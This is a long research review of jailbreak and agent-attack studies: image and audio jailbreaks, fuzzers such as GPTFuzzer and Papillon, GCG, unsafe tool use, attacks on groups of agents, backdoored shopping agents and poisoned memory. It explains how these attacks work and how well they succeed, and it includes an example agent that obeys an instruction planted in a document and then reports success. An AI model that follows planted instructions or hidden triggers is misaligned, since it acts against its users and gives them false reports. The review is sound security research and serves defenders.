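Other researchers have used altered pixels to jailbreak models. In *Jailbreak Vision Language Models via Bi-Modal Adversarial Prompt* (2024), Ying, Liu and colleagues, mostly from Beihang University with a co-author at Fudan, combined an altered picture with a reworded request. They optimised a single picture to make the target model respond agreeably to any request. A language model then analysed each refusal and reworded the request, up to five times. Optimising the picture requires white-box access to the target model,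 while rewording the request requires only its answers.

The researchers tested LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP on requests in 13 categories. ChatGPT judged the answers and three volunteers checked them. On MiniGPT-4, the combined attack had an average success rate of 68.2%, compared with 47.8% and 44.0% for two earlier methods that relied on the picture, and 37.4% without an attack. Some of the improvement over the earlier methods may come from the extra tries that rewording provides.

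Ying and colleagues also removed each part of the attack in turn. The success rate fell without the optimised picture, and blank or noisy pictures were poor substitutes, so the picture's content mattered. The rate also fell significantly without the rewording.

Attacks were less effective when transferred to other models. Those developed on LLaVA did not work well on MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP, and vice versa. The researchers suggest that this is because MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP share a type of connector and a base language model that LLaVA does not use. They also tried 50 requests on each of four commercial models (Gemini, ChatGLM, Qwen and ERNIE Bot). Some attacks succeeded, but the average success rate was 22.5 percentage points lower than for transfer between the open models.

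A single optimised image can work for many requests. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (2024) tested one on 100 requests not used to optimise it and reported a 92% success rate on MiniGPT-v2. The attack was white-box, so this result doesn't show whether it would work on closed models.

### Requests divided between a picture and a sentence

A filter that checks text and pictures separately could miss a request whose meaning is clear only when the two are combined. HADES, the attack that Li and colleagues built on their tests with blank and harmful pictures, partly exploits this weakness. It moves the harmful phrase from the instruction into a picture and puts a reference to the picture in its place. The remaining text looks harmless, but the picture does not, particularly after the next step adds a harmful image from an image generator. On open models, the researchers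 also added a strip of optimised pixels.

The table shows the success rates as they added each part, using the same 750 instructions.

| Model | Phrase in both text and picture | Phrase in picture only | Plus generated image | Plus optimised pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65.6% | 58.1% | 78.5% | 90.3% |
| LLaVA with Llama 2 | 31.1% | 37.6% | 64.9% | 82.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 34.4% | 51.3% | 71.6% | not tested |
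| GPT-4V | 1.7% | 3.2% | 15.1% | not tested |

Removing the harmful phrase from the text made the attack less effective on LLaVA-1.5 and more effective on Gemini. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to LLaVA-1.5's difficulty in reading text in pictures, because it often failed to identify the subject of the instruction. They expect such attacks to work better as models improve at reading. But GPT-4V also read well and had the lowest attack success rates, so better reading doesn't necessarily make a model unsafe.

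The generated image raised the success rate by 12 to 27 points. This may be because the image was harmful or because it helped the model understand the instruction. Testing a harmless image of the same subject would help separate these explanations.

The comparison between open and closed models is slightly unequal because the researchers gave the open models up to five tries at reading the displayed phrase, to compensate for their weaker vision. GPT-4V's average combines very different results across subjects. It answered 27% of the instructions on privacy and 25% of those on financial crime, but only 1% of those on self-harm.

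In a later version of FigStep, Gong and colleagues split the harmful phrase across several pictures, so that none contained a meaningful harmful phrase on its own, and relied on the model to combine them. This attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 questions for GPT-4V and 62% for GPT-4o, well above the rates for the original FigStep. The researchers could not test it on the open models in the study, which accepted only one picture at a time.

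HADES had a success rate of 15% against GPT-4V, while the divided version of FigStep reached 70%. Both the attacks and the way they were measured differ. For FigStep, Gong and colleagues allowed five tries, had people read the answers and included questions that call for professional advice. For HADES, Li and colleagues used an automatic judge and did not include such questions.

### What the benchmarks measure

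Gong and colleagues released their 500 questions as a benchmark, SafeBench. Three of its ten categories cover legal, financial and health advice, which the usage policies restrict but which is much less dangerous than help with a crime. MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 answered 67% of the typed questions in these three categories and 5% in the other seven. FigStep raised those rates to 96% and 77%. The overall increase, from 23.8% to 82.6%, therefore understates how much the attack weakened refusals on the more harmful topics.

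The same problem affects the 13 categories that Ying and colleagues used. Five of them cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. The table shows averages calculated from their results on MiniGPT-4.

| Categories | No attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying, government decisions and professional advice (5) | 89% | 92% |
| Other categories, such as fraud and hate speech (8) | 5% | 53% |
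| All 13 | 37% | 68% |

The model already answered requests in five categories before the attack, and including them raises the attack's final success rate but lowers its measured effect. The attack increased the success rate by 31 points overall, but by 48 points in the other eight categories. A study that reports only the overall average can therefore make an attack look more successful but less damaging than it is.

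The Renmin collection leaves out those categories. Each of its instructions contains one harmful thing or action that a picture can show. This suits a study of vision but excludes requests that are hard to illustrate. None of these three collections includes harmless questions about similar pictures, so researchers can't use them to detect over-refusal.

### Sound

Models that accept speech convert it into vectors, much as vision-language models do with pictures, so safety training on text may not cover speech either. Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025), at Henan University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, include audio jailbreaks in their survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* and mention attacks that simulate emotion. Another survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), describes a 2025 attack by Geng and colleagues that optimises either a picture or a sound until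 its vectors resemble those of a chosen instruction, so the attacker needs no harmful text. Researchers could test whether sound itself weakens refusal by giving a model the same requests as text and as neutral speech, then repeat them as emotional speech to measure the added effect of emotion.

### Attacks since 2025

Researchers have continued to find multimodal attacks, including the black-box methods in *PolyJailbreak* (2025) and *Dressed in Authority* (2026). *Align is not Enough* (2025) reports that its attack outperforms earlier ones and attributes the danger to the interaction between text and newer kinds of input. The 2026 survey of multimodal attacks attributes models' vulnerability to weak safety training across different kinds of input and a more general failure to handle unfamiliar inputs.

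New attacks show that the weakness persists, but they don't show whether the gap between text and image safety has narrowed. Measuring the gap requires giving a model the same harmful requests as text and as images, then subtracting the text success rate from the image success rate. A model that answers 5% of the requests as text and 40% as images has a gap of 35 points. If its successor answers 20% and 45%, the gap has shrunk to 25 points, even though the successor is less safe with both kinds of input.

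The matched comparisons from Tsinghua and Renmin date from 2023 and 2024 and cover models that developers have since replaced. They show no steady improvement. Between GPT-4V and the newer GPT-4o, the gap rose from 16 to 20 points with the original FigStep but fell from 52 to 34 with the divided version. Each test used only 50 questions, so neither change is strong evidence of a trend. Differences between developers were clearer. In the Renmin tests, a harmful photograph raised Gemini Pro Vision's rate by 31 points and GPT-4V's by two.

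In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 much more resistant to HADES by training it on harmful and harmless tasks involving pictures. This suggests that the original model was vulnerable partly because its training included too few such examples.

Researchers also disagree about whether optimised pictures transfer to closed models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites one paper whose title reports failures to find transferable image jailbreaks, and another whose title claims over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The two claims need not conflict. The Bard study shows that a picture can make a closed model misidentify an object without making it comply with a harmful request. The Beihang and Renmin results suggest that jailbreak pictures transfer best between models with shared components, and the makers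 of closed models rarely disclose which components they use.

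## Automated search for jailbreaks

Most of the attacks described so far began with a person's idea for disguising a request. Researchers with a background in software security have instead used a technique called fuzzing, in which a program generates and tests large numbers of jailbreaks. Several work at Wuhan University, Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A program can try far more inputs than a person could, but its success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed and the test used to identify a success.

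### How fuzzing works

Fuzzing means looking for faults in software by feeding it many unusual inputs. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) dates the technique to 1990. To test a calendar program, for example, a fuzzer might start with the date 14 March 2025 and alter it by deleting the month, adding a digit or making the year negative. If an altered date crashes the program or makes it run code that no earlier date had reached, the fuzzer saves that date and alters it further; otherwise, it discards it.

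The same loop works on language models. A fuzzer starts with known jailbreaks, varies one of them, sends it to the model with a harmful request and has a judge score the answer. It keeps the variations that work and continues until it runs out of queries. Always varying the most successful jailbreak could produce many near-copies of it, so Yu and colleagues made their fuzzer also return to jailbreaks it had neglected.

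Harmful answers are harder to identify than the crashes that software fuzzers look for. Jailbreak fuzzing uses a judge both to measure success and to guide the search, so if the judge wrongly labels an answer harmful, the fuzzer may stop too early or build on a variation that never worked.

### FuzzLLM

*FuzzLLM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used only part of this loop. It generated a large set of jailbreaks in advance and did not use the answers to improve them. An index entry for the conference version (Yao, Zhang and Harris, 2024) lists the institutions as the University of California, Irvine, and Wuhan University.

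The researchers started with three kinds of jailbreak: role-play, restrictions on the form of the answer, and direct pressure to break the rules. Using these alone, in pairs or all together gives seven classes. For each class, the program combined different wordings with 24 prohibited questions. The researchers then tested a random sample of 300 inputs per class, 2,100 in total, on eight models.

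*FuzzLLM* (2023) had an overall success rate of 13.5% on GPT-4, 23.6% on GPT-3.5 and between 51% and 75% on six open-weight models. Combining techniques sometimes raised the rate a great deal. On GPT-4, role-play alone succeeded 5.5% of the time and restrictions on the answer 6.4%, but the two together succeeded 38.3% of the time. Adding the third technique lowered the rate to 17.7%.

The researchers also tested reworded versions of existing jailbreaks on the same questions. FuzzLLM beat these by 1.6 percentage points on GPT-4 and 0.5 on GPT-3.5, but did worse on the open model Vicuna. Its judge, another copy of Vicuna, mislabelled about 4% of answers in a manual check, so gains this small are weak evidence that FuzzLLM is better. The combined classes alone did better, succeeding 19.6% of the time on GPT-4 compared with 11.9% for the reworded jailbreaks.

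Vicuna tended to repeat a prohibited question before responding to it. When the researchers cut answers very short, the judge sometimes received only the repeated question and classified it as harmful. This error raised the success rate from about 75% to 82%.

### GPTFuzzer and where its authors work

GPTFuzzer uses the full loop. Yu and colleagues collected 77 human-written jailbreaks and tried them with 100 harmful questions. The best one worked for 99 of the questions on ChatGPT. On a small version of Llama 2, which had stricter safety training, only 54 questions could be answered using any of the 77.

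The researchers then gave the fuzzer up to 500 queries for each of the 46 remaining questions. Starting from the five most effective jailbreaks, it succeeded on all 46, with an average of 22 queries. Starting from jailbreaks that had never worked on Llama 2, it succeeded on 21, with an average of 359 queries. A variation of a jailbreak may therefore work on a model even if the original never does.

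Three of GPTFuzzer's four authors worked at Northwestern University in the United States, and the fourth worked at Ant Group, a Chinese company. One of the Northwestern researchers did part of the work during an internship at Ant. Classified by institution, the paper belongs to the United States and, because of Ant, China, but not to any Chinese university, although someone guessing from the authors' names would probably count it as Chinese university research.

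### MasterKey

*MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was also an international project, with five of its nine authors at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, two at Huazhong, and one each in Australia and the United States. The team first tested 85 existing jailbreaks on four commercial chatbots, using 20 questions and ten rounds. The jailbreaks worked on about 21% of queries to GPT-3.5 and 7% to GPT-4, but on less than 1% to Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

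The researchers suspected that Bard and Bing Chat had extra filters, so they measured how long the services took to respond. They borrowed this method from a database attack that uses delays to reveal information the system does not display. From the timings, they inferred that both services checked answers for forbidden words while the model was still writing, but they could not see the filters to confirm this.

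They then trained a version of Vicuna to rewrite jailbreaks, rewarding it for rewrites that worked on more questions and chatbots. For comparison, they had ordinary models rewrite the same 85 jailbreaks. The full experiment took 272,000 queries. The success rates in the table are averages over four kinds of prohibited content.

| Chatbot | Existing jailbreaks | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by MasterKey |
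|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1% | 32.7% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4 | 7.2% | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Bard | 0.4% | 2.1% | 14.5% |
| Bing Chat | 0.6% | 1.5% | 13.6% |

MasterKey's average success rate was 21.6%, compared with 7.3% for the existing jailbreaks. The comparison with GPT-4's rewrites is fairer because it separates the effect of special training from that of rewording. MasterKey's advantage was largest on Bard and Bing Chat, where it may come partly from what the timing experiment showed about the filters.

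These rates are per query, which makes them look low beside those of other studies. If each query had an independent 14.5% chance of success, at least one of ten queries would succeed 79% of the time. Any attempt to answer also counted as a success, whether or not the answer was accurate.

### Harmful text in the model's own answer

*Making Them Ask and Answer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the Chinese Academy of Sciences study from the USENIX Security conference, focused on why jailbreaks work. It argued that safety training treats the two sides of a conversation differently. Developers train a model on many harmful requests from users, each followed by a refusal. The model's own side of the conversation rarely contains a harmful request, so the model gets little practice at refusing after one has appeared there.

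Let *x* be a conversation in which the user states a harmful request, and *x*′ one in which the same request appears in the model's own answer. The researchers' claim is that

*p*(refusal | *x*) > *p*(refusal | *x*′).

The training data's format makes this worse because special markers separate the user's words from the model's. The model learns to treat the two differently, so a refusal learned on one may not carry over to the other.

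The attack disguises a request and leads the model to restate it in its answer. Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 91.1% on the GPT-4 chatbot, 89.2% on the GPT-4 API and 93.3% on GPT-3.5. The method is black-box and, unlike most automated attacks, needs no second language model to write the inputs.

This could explain why models in Fudan University's scrambled-request experiments could often restore a request's meaning and still answer it. But developers do not publish their safety training data, so the researchers could check the explanation only by observing how trained models behave. If they are right, developers should train models on conversations in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal.

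### Papillon

*Papillon* (2024) is a later fuzzing study. Four of its eight authors worked at Wuhan University, one at Zhejiang University and three, including the first author, at Nanyang Technological University. Gong, Li and colleagues presented it at USENIX Security in 2025.

Papillon needs no existing jailbreaks because a helper model writes the first ones. The helper model then varies those that work. The researchers tested seven models, allowed up to 100 queries per question and had GPT-4 judge the final results. The success rates are all multiples of two percentage points, which suggests a test set of 50 questions.

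Papillon jailbroke GPT-4 on 80% of the questions and Google's Gemini-Pro on 82%. Rival methods reached at most 22% and 12%, respectively. On the small Llama 2 model, Papillon led by only 58% to 52%, a difference of about three questions.

The high figures for GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro may be partly luck. The researchers repeated the test with limits of 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 queries. A longer search keeps the successes it has already found, yet the rate on Gemini-Pro fell from 82% with 100 queries to 68% with 150, so random variation between runs must be large. The headline comparison uses the 100-query limit, which gave the highest rate on both models.

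Papillon also shows how much the judge affects a search. The success rate on GPT-4 was 40% with a small classifier that checked only whether an answer was harmful. It rose to 80% when the researchers added a second judge to check that the answer addressed the question, presumably because the program no longer stopped at harmful but irrelevant answers.

The helper model did not need to be advanced. Replacing GPT-3.5 with a small open model left the success rate on GPT-4 at 80%.

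### Gradient-guided and black-box search

Fuzzers rely only on a model's answers, but a white-box attacker can also use its gradients. The best-known white-box method is GCG, which Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a string of text to a harmful request and uses gradients to look for changes to the string that make an affirmative answer more likely.

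GCG can therefore attack a closed model only by transfer, using jailbreaks developed on another model. A black-box fuzzer has the considerable advantage of working on the closed model directly. Papillon's jailbreaks succeeded on GPT-4 at most 16% of the time when developed on another model, compared with 80% when developed on GPT-4 itself. Transferred jailbreaks worked much better on weaker models, succeeding between 40% and 78% of the time on Vicuna and the Chinese model Baichuan2.

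Gradient-guided search requires computing power, while black-box search on a commercial model requires paid queries. Gong and colleagues estimated that attacking GPT-4 with ten questions cost about $23 with GPTFuzzer and about $12 with PAIR, in which a second language model revises each failed attempt. Both methods succeeded on three of the ten questions. PAIR used almost twice as many queries, but they were much shorter.

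In the Papillon study, GCG had success rates of only 10% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama 2. This was not a fair test of what gradients can achieve, because the researchers ran GCG for only a fifth of the steps used in the original GCG study. They also suspected that the original study's judge had counted some failures as successes.

Another weakness of GCG is that its strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter can detect them by their perplexity, the measure that Tsinghua's ONION defence uses to find suspicious words. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *AutoJailbreak* that correcting the spelling of GCG inputs lowered their success rate on Llama 2 from 100% to 3.6%, though the percentages suggest a sample of only 28 inputs. Papillon writes ordinary sentences, and a perplexity filter did not lower its success rate on GPT-4.

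### Combining attacks in AutoJailbreak

AutoJailbreak has seven authors, five from Huazhong and one each from Fordham University and IBM. The paper reviews 28 attacks and combines the best parts of existing ones into two new attacks. One follows the fuzzing loop, and the other works like PAIR, with a second model revising the request after each answer. The paper tests both on eight models with 96 harmful requests.

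The fuzzing attack succeeded on 99% of requests to Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral. On Llama 2 it succeeded on 63.5%, compared with 13.5% for the better of two earlier methods. On GPT-4 it reached 65.6%, below GPTFuzzer's 77.1%. Its 5.2% score on Claude may not include any real successes, because the judge marked 8.2% of failed attacks as successful in a separate check.

The revising attack reached 80.2% on GPT-4, compared with 30.2% for TAP, an earlier method that discards unpromising attempts before sending them. However, the researchers used GPT-4 as the attacking model for their method and the weaker GPT-3.5 for TAP, so some or all of the improvement may come from the stronger attacking model.

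Lu and colleagues also counted off-topic answers, which were neither harmful nor refusals. On Llama 2, the revising attack produced harmful answers 16.7% of the time, and it failed more often through off-topic answers (56.2%) than through refusals (27.1%).

### Whether the advances hold up

Papillon and AutoJailbreak both test GPTFuzzer, PAIR and TAP on Llama 2 and GPT-4. Their results differ so much that even the best method is not the same in both papers.

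| Method | Llama 2: Papillon study | Llama 2: AutoJailbreak study | GPT-4: Papillon study | GPT-4: AutoJailbreak study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 38% | 10.4% | 22% | 77.1% |
| PAIR | 18% | 5.2% | 12% | 28.1% |
| TAP | 52% | 3.1% | 2% | 30.2% |

TAP was the best of the three on Llama 2 in one study and the worst in the other. The studies used different questions, judges and settings, and possibly different versions of the models. For instance, Lu and colleagues started GPTFuzzer from three jailbreaks, while its creators had used 77. A stricter judge alone could not explain the differences in the table, because it would lower the rates on both models, and the AutoJailbreak rates are lower on Llama 2 but higher on GPT-4.

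Fudan University's EasyJailbreak makes such comparisons easier to run consistently. Lu and colleagues describe it as putting 12 attacks into one framework built around a similar loop of variation and selection. Like Tsinghua's OpenAttack, it gives researchers common code for rival methods. Lu and colleagues object that testing with a toolkit of existing attacks may underestimate what a stronger, combined attack could do.

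*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions and eight defences. It found that attacks based on hand-made rules of thumb could succeed often, but that defences stopped them easily. A new attack's lead over others on an undefended model may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on a defended one.

Rankings can be unreliable even when methods are tested under a common protocol. JailbreakRadar uses the judge whose reported successes were mostly false alarms in *JailMeter*, and it has the same numbers of attacks and questions as the study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised for including harmless requests. There is good evidence that automated search can break many models, but only weak evidence of how much each new method improves on the last.

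### Research from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies give language models more control over the search. The survey *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes JailFuzzer, which attacks image generators. Its language-model agents write the variations and judge the results, so it needs no inside knowledge of its target. Safety training can limit this approach because the attacking model may refuse to help. Lu and colleagues found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and Claude refused to write jailbreaks, so they used GPT-4 instead.

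*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tianjin University and Monash University in Australia, varies the chat template, the formatting, normally hidden from users, that marks who is speaking. It searches for changes that weaken a model's refusals without reducing its accuracy on ordinary tasks. The Chinese Academy of Sciences researchers had already suggested that refusals depend on this formatting. The weakness matters most for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can change its template, while users of a commercial chatbot usually cannot.

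Other papers try to make the search more efficient. In *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), Goel, Wu and colleagues found that existing template-based attacks had limitations in practice and developed a faster fuzzer. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026) also aims to reduce the number of queries. Fewer queries make an attack cheaper and harder for a provider to notice, but they also let a developer run more tests on the same budget.

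### Uses for defenders

The same programs can help developers with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after every change to check that fixed faults have not returned. Yu and colleagues showed that the old tests alone are not enough. An update to ChatGPT had blocked one jailbreak, but adding text to the beginning made it work again. A developer could use a fuzzer to test many variations of each blocked jailbreak before releasing an update.

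Developers can also train models on successful attacks. Yao and colleagues designed FuzzLLM partly for this purpose, because a developer with only a few examples may teach a model to refuse those exact inputs and little else. But Wei and colleagues found that training on some kinds of attack may not protect against others. A developer should therefore leave some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data and test the model on them, and also test it on harmless requests to check for over-refusal.

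Fuzzing can also help estimate how often rare failures occur, if the developer tests a random sample. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to *n* independent test inputs. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on inputs of that kind is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A service that received a million such inputs a day could still give up to 1,000 harmful answers daily.

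FuzzLLM's random sampling suits this kind of estimate, although 24 questions are too few to represent all harmful requests. GPTFuzzer and Papillon are unsuitable because they concentrate on inputs likely to work. Their success rates show what a persistent attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary users would see a failure.

When failures are rare, people need to check the answers that an automated judge flags. In the GPTFuzzer paper's test, its judge wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless answers. At that rate, 3,000 tests of a model that never failed would produce about 81 false alarms. The judge also missed about 6% of harmful answers, so reviewers should read a sample of the unflagged answers.

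## Simulated tests of agents, tools and retrieval

A chatbot's harmful answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. An agent can do harm directly, because it calls tools, which are programs that search the web, edit files, send messages or buy things. It works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out and returns a result, and the model reads the result before choosing again. In the notation of Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, slightly simplified, the model draws each action from

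*p*(next action | request, earlier actions, earlier results).

An attacker can alter the request to an agent, plant instructions in the results its tools or searches return, or change the model itself by tampering with the training data. Many agents also keep a memory of past tasks, so a planted instruction can affect later ones. Researchers mostly test these attacks in simulations, because a successful attack on a real agent could delete files or spend money.

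### How a document can mislead an agent

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to book a room for a birthday lunch. The agent retrieves the booking rules from a shared folder, but someone has edited the page to include an instruction that any AI assistant should also order twelve potted ferns. The agent books the room, orders the ferns and reports that everything is arranged.

A filter for harmful text would not flag the fern order, because ordering ferns is a normal use of the tool. The order is a failure only because the user never asked for it. If the agent saves its steps and later retrieves them as an example, it may order ferns again even after someone has corrected the page.

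A test of this agent needs to measure both how often the attack makes it order the ferns and how often it books the room. An agent that can't use the ordering tool will always resist the attack, but it won't be much use for other tasks.

### Backdoors in shopping and translation agents

Two researchers at Renmin and Peking universities led the backdoor study, and a co-author worked at Tencent's WeChat AI. Unlike the textual backdoors from Tsinghua, which relied on unusual wording, this one used ordinary triggers such as the word "sneakers", so customers would activate it unknowingly, to the attacker's benefit.

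Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model to use a simulated online shop, adding up to 50 poisoned examples to about 350 normal ones. In one attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas products. In another, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers whenever they appeared in the results, even if others suited the customer better. They tested each attack with 100 requests and counted a success when the agent's reasoning and actions showed the planted behaviour.

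| Poisoned examples | Success, trigger in request | Success, trigger in search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 100% | 78% |

The normal agent already behaved like the backdoored one in 9% of the search-result tests, so five poisoned examples had little effect there. Forty poisoned examples made up about 10% of the shopping data and 2% of all the training data.

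Nine of the 12 backdoored agents completed more sneaker purchases than the normal agent, and the other three completed fewer. The agents trained on 50 poisoned examples completed 94% and 89% of the requests in the two tests, compared with 86% for the normal agent in both. Completion rates alone would not have revealed the harm. The score for how well the purchases met the customer's request fell from 65 to 48 in one test and from 64 to 40 in the other. Some of the second drop may come from the extra training, since an agent given 50 additional clean examples scored 55.

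The third attack made an agent use a particular translation tool. The training data had about 4,000 examples, 80 of them about translation, and the researchers varied how many of the 80 used the chosen tool. The agent learned to prefer that tool and completed about as many tasks as before. The user would still get a correct translation, but whoever ran the tool could read the text.

Yang and colleagues tested one defence on the shopping agents. This detector looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal representations. When set to reject 5% of clean examples, it missed at least 95% of the poisoned ones, and at least 83% even when the researchers specified which step to check. They did not measure how many fewer tasks the agents would complete because of false alarms on clean examples.

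*BackdoorAgent* (2026) compares attacks on different parts of an agent. With a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 78% of attacks on memory, 60% of attacks on tools and 44% of attacks on planning.

### Unsafe tool use

A model without a backdoor can also misuse tools. *ToolSword* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), a Fudan University study, tested 11 models with 100 simulated tools and 440 test cases. The tests covered the user's request, the choice of tool and the tool's result. The researchers scored the answers by hand and gave the same tests to people.

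| Test | Cases | What counted as failure | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 55 | Not refusing | 62.6% | 3.6% |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak | 165 | Not refusing | 61.9% | 3.6% |
| Tools with swapped names | 55 | Choosing the wrong tool | 94.5% | 0% |
| Tools with risks in their descriptions | 55 | Choosing a risky tool | 81.8% | 0% |
| Harmful text in a tool's result | 55 | Passing it on | 90.7% | 0% |
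| False or conflicting facts in a tool's result | 55 | Passing them on | 96.2% | 29.1% |

Jailbreaks made no difference on average, because several models designed for tool use already accepted every harmful request without one. The most direct evidence that tools weaken refusal comes from giving GPT-3.5 the same requests with and without tools. Under one jailbreak, its failure rate was 12.7% without tools and 100% with them.

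The tests with swapped names are less informative about safety. They show that models rely too much on a tool's name and too little on its description, which could cause harm but isn't the same as complying with a harmful request. Models also favored tools' output over their own knowledge. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered all the common-sense questions correctly without tools but repeated the tools' errors every time.

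Some apparent safety came from a lack of ability. ChatGLM-3-6B, the smallest model, relayed harmful text from a tool in 65.5% of cases, well below the average. But in 27.3% of cases it stopped after receiving the tool's result, and it identified the text as harmful in only 1.8%.

Ye and colleagues did not test a defence. The closest they came was testing RoTLLaMA, a model trained to cope with misleading tool descriptions and other noise. It chose the wrong tool in 67.3% of the swapped-name tests, the lowest rate of any model, but it accepted every plain harmful request, so training a model to choose tools more reliably doesn't necessarily teach it when to refuse.

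### Groups of agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents. *Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Tsinghua and the companies Kuaishou and RealAI, attacked three such systems. The largest, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents that play executives, a programmer and a reviewer.

The researchers rewrote the description of the whole system that the agents receive before starting work, then made harmful requests. They measured success in three ways, as the percentage of answers without a refusal, with some harmful content, and with full harmful detail. The percentages suggest a test set of 72 requests.

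| System | Agents | No refusal | Some harmful content | Full harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1 | 88.9% | 41.7% | 15.3% |
| CAMEL with GPT-3.5 | 2 | 94.4% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| MetaGPT with GPT-3.5 | 5 | 98.6% | 47.2% | 31.9% |
| ChatDev with GPT-3.5 | 7 | 98.6% | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 1 | 61.1% | 30.6% | 20.8% |
| ChatDev with GPT-4 | 7 | 87.5% | 43.1% | 38.9% |

The results depend heavily on how success is measured. GPT-3.5 was almost as vulnerable alone as in ChatDev by the weakest measure, but it gave full harmful detail more than twice as often in ChatDev.

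Tian and colleagues concluded that attacks succeed more often when there are more agents. The table doesn't establish this, because the systems also differ in their roles, instructions and ways of working. The researchers also gave a group ten conversational steps and a single agent only five. A better test would add agents to one system while keeping the number of steps fixed.

In another experiment, the researchers used a second language-model system to rewrite the role of one ChatDev agent at a time. Attacks through the chief product officer avoided a refusal 80.6% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the programmer and 0% for the reviewer. The researchers describe a domino effect, in which a compromised senior agent leads the others to comply. But the reviewer's score doesn't prove that reviewers resist attacks, because ChatDev's agents work in sequence and an earlier, unmodified agent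 may have ended the task before the reviewer saw it.

Someone who can rewrite an agent's role usually controls the software, so this attack resembles a jailbreak by the operator more than an outsider's prompt injection. Tian and colleagues proposed filtering role descriptions, safety training for groups of agents, and screening the programs and images that agents produce. They tested none of these defenses, so it is unknown how many fewer tasks agents would complete with them in place.

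### Poisoned memory and Agent Security Bench

Before an agent acts, it may retrieve relevant documents or records of similar past tasks. An attacker who adds a false record can mislead the agent without changing the current request. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this attack alongside others. Four of its eight authors, including the first, worked at Zhejiang University, and the other four worked at Rutgers University in the United States.

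Agent Security Bench clearly has authors from mainland universities. In it, Zhang and colleagues cite six earlier studies of poisoned memory or retrieval. The citations list authors but not their institutions, and readers can't tell from names alone which studies came from mainland universities, as GPTFuzzer illustrates.

The benchmark simulates ten kinds of work, including finance and online retail, with 50 ordinary tasks and 400 attack tasks. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the tools that the attacker wants. The average success rates across 13 models were:

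| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the user's request | 72.7% |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's result | 27.6% |
| Poisoned memory | 7.9% |
| All three combined | 84.3% |
| Backdoor in the agent's own instructions | 42.1% |

The researchers call the first attack direct prompt injection, but only the second is prompt injection in the usual sense. The backdoor needs no training, because the attacker puts worked examples into the agent's instructions that show an extra step whenever a trigger phrase appears. The backdoor succeeded on every task with GPT-4o and on 17.5% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

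Poisoned memory was the weakest attack, partly because the attacker could not inspect the database and had to get false plans into it indirectly. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier attacks on agents' memory assumed the attacker knew its structure. The 7.9% average is therefore not an upper limit, and the rate for one small Llama model was 25.7%. Adding poisoned memory to attacks that put instructions in the user's request raised their average success rate from 72.7% to 83.0%, but it did not help attacks through tool results.

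### Attack success and ability

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks an agent completed without an attack, to check whether it could do its job. A task counted as complete if the agent used all the required tools.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66.5% | 54.8% |
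| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 4% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 20.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 19.0% |

Mixtral had the lowest attack success rate but completed no ordinary tasks, so its rate is poor evidence of security. Low ability did not always protect a model, as Qwen2-72B completed 4% of its ordinary tasks but carried out more than half of the attacks. This may be because the attacks were easier. The injected instructions told the agent exactly which tool to use, while an ordinary task required it to work out which tools it needed.

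The researchers combined the two results in a single score,

net resilient performance = tasks completed without attack × (1 − attack success rate).

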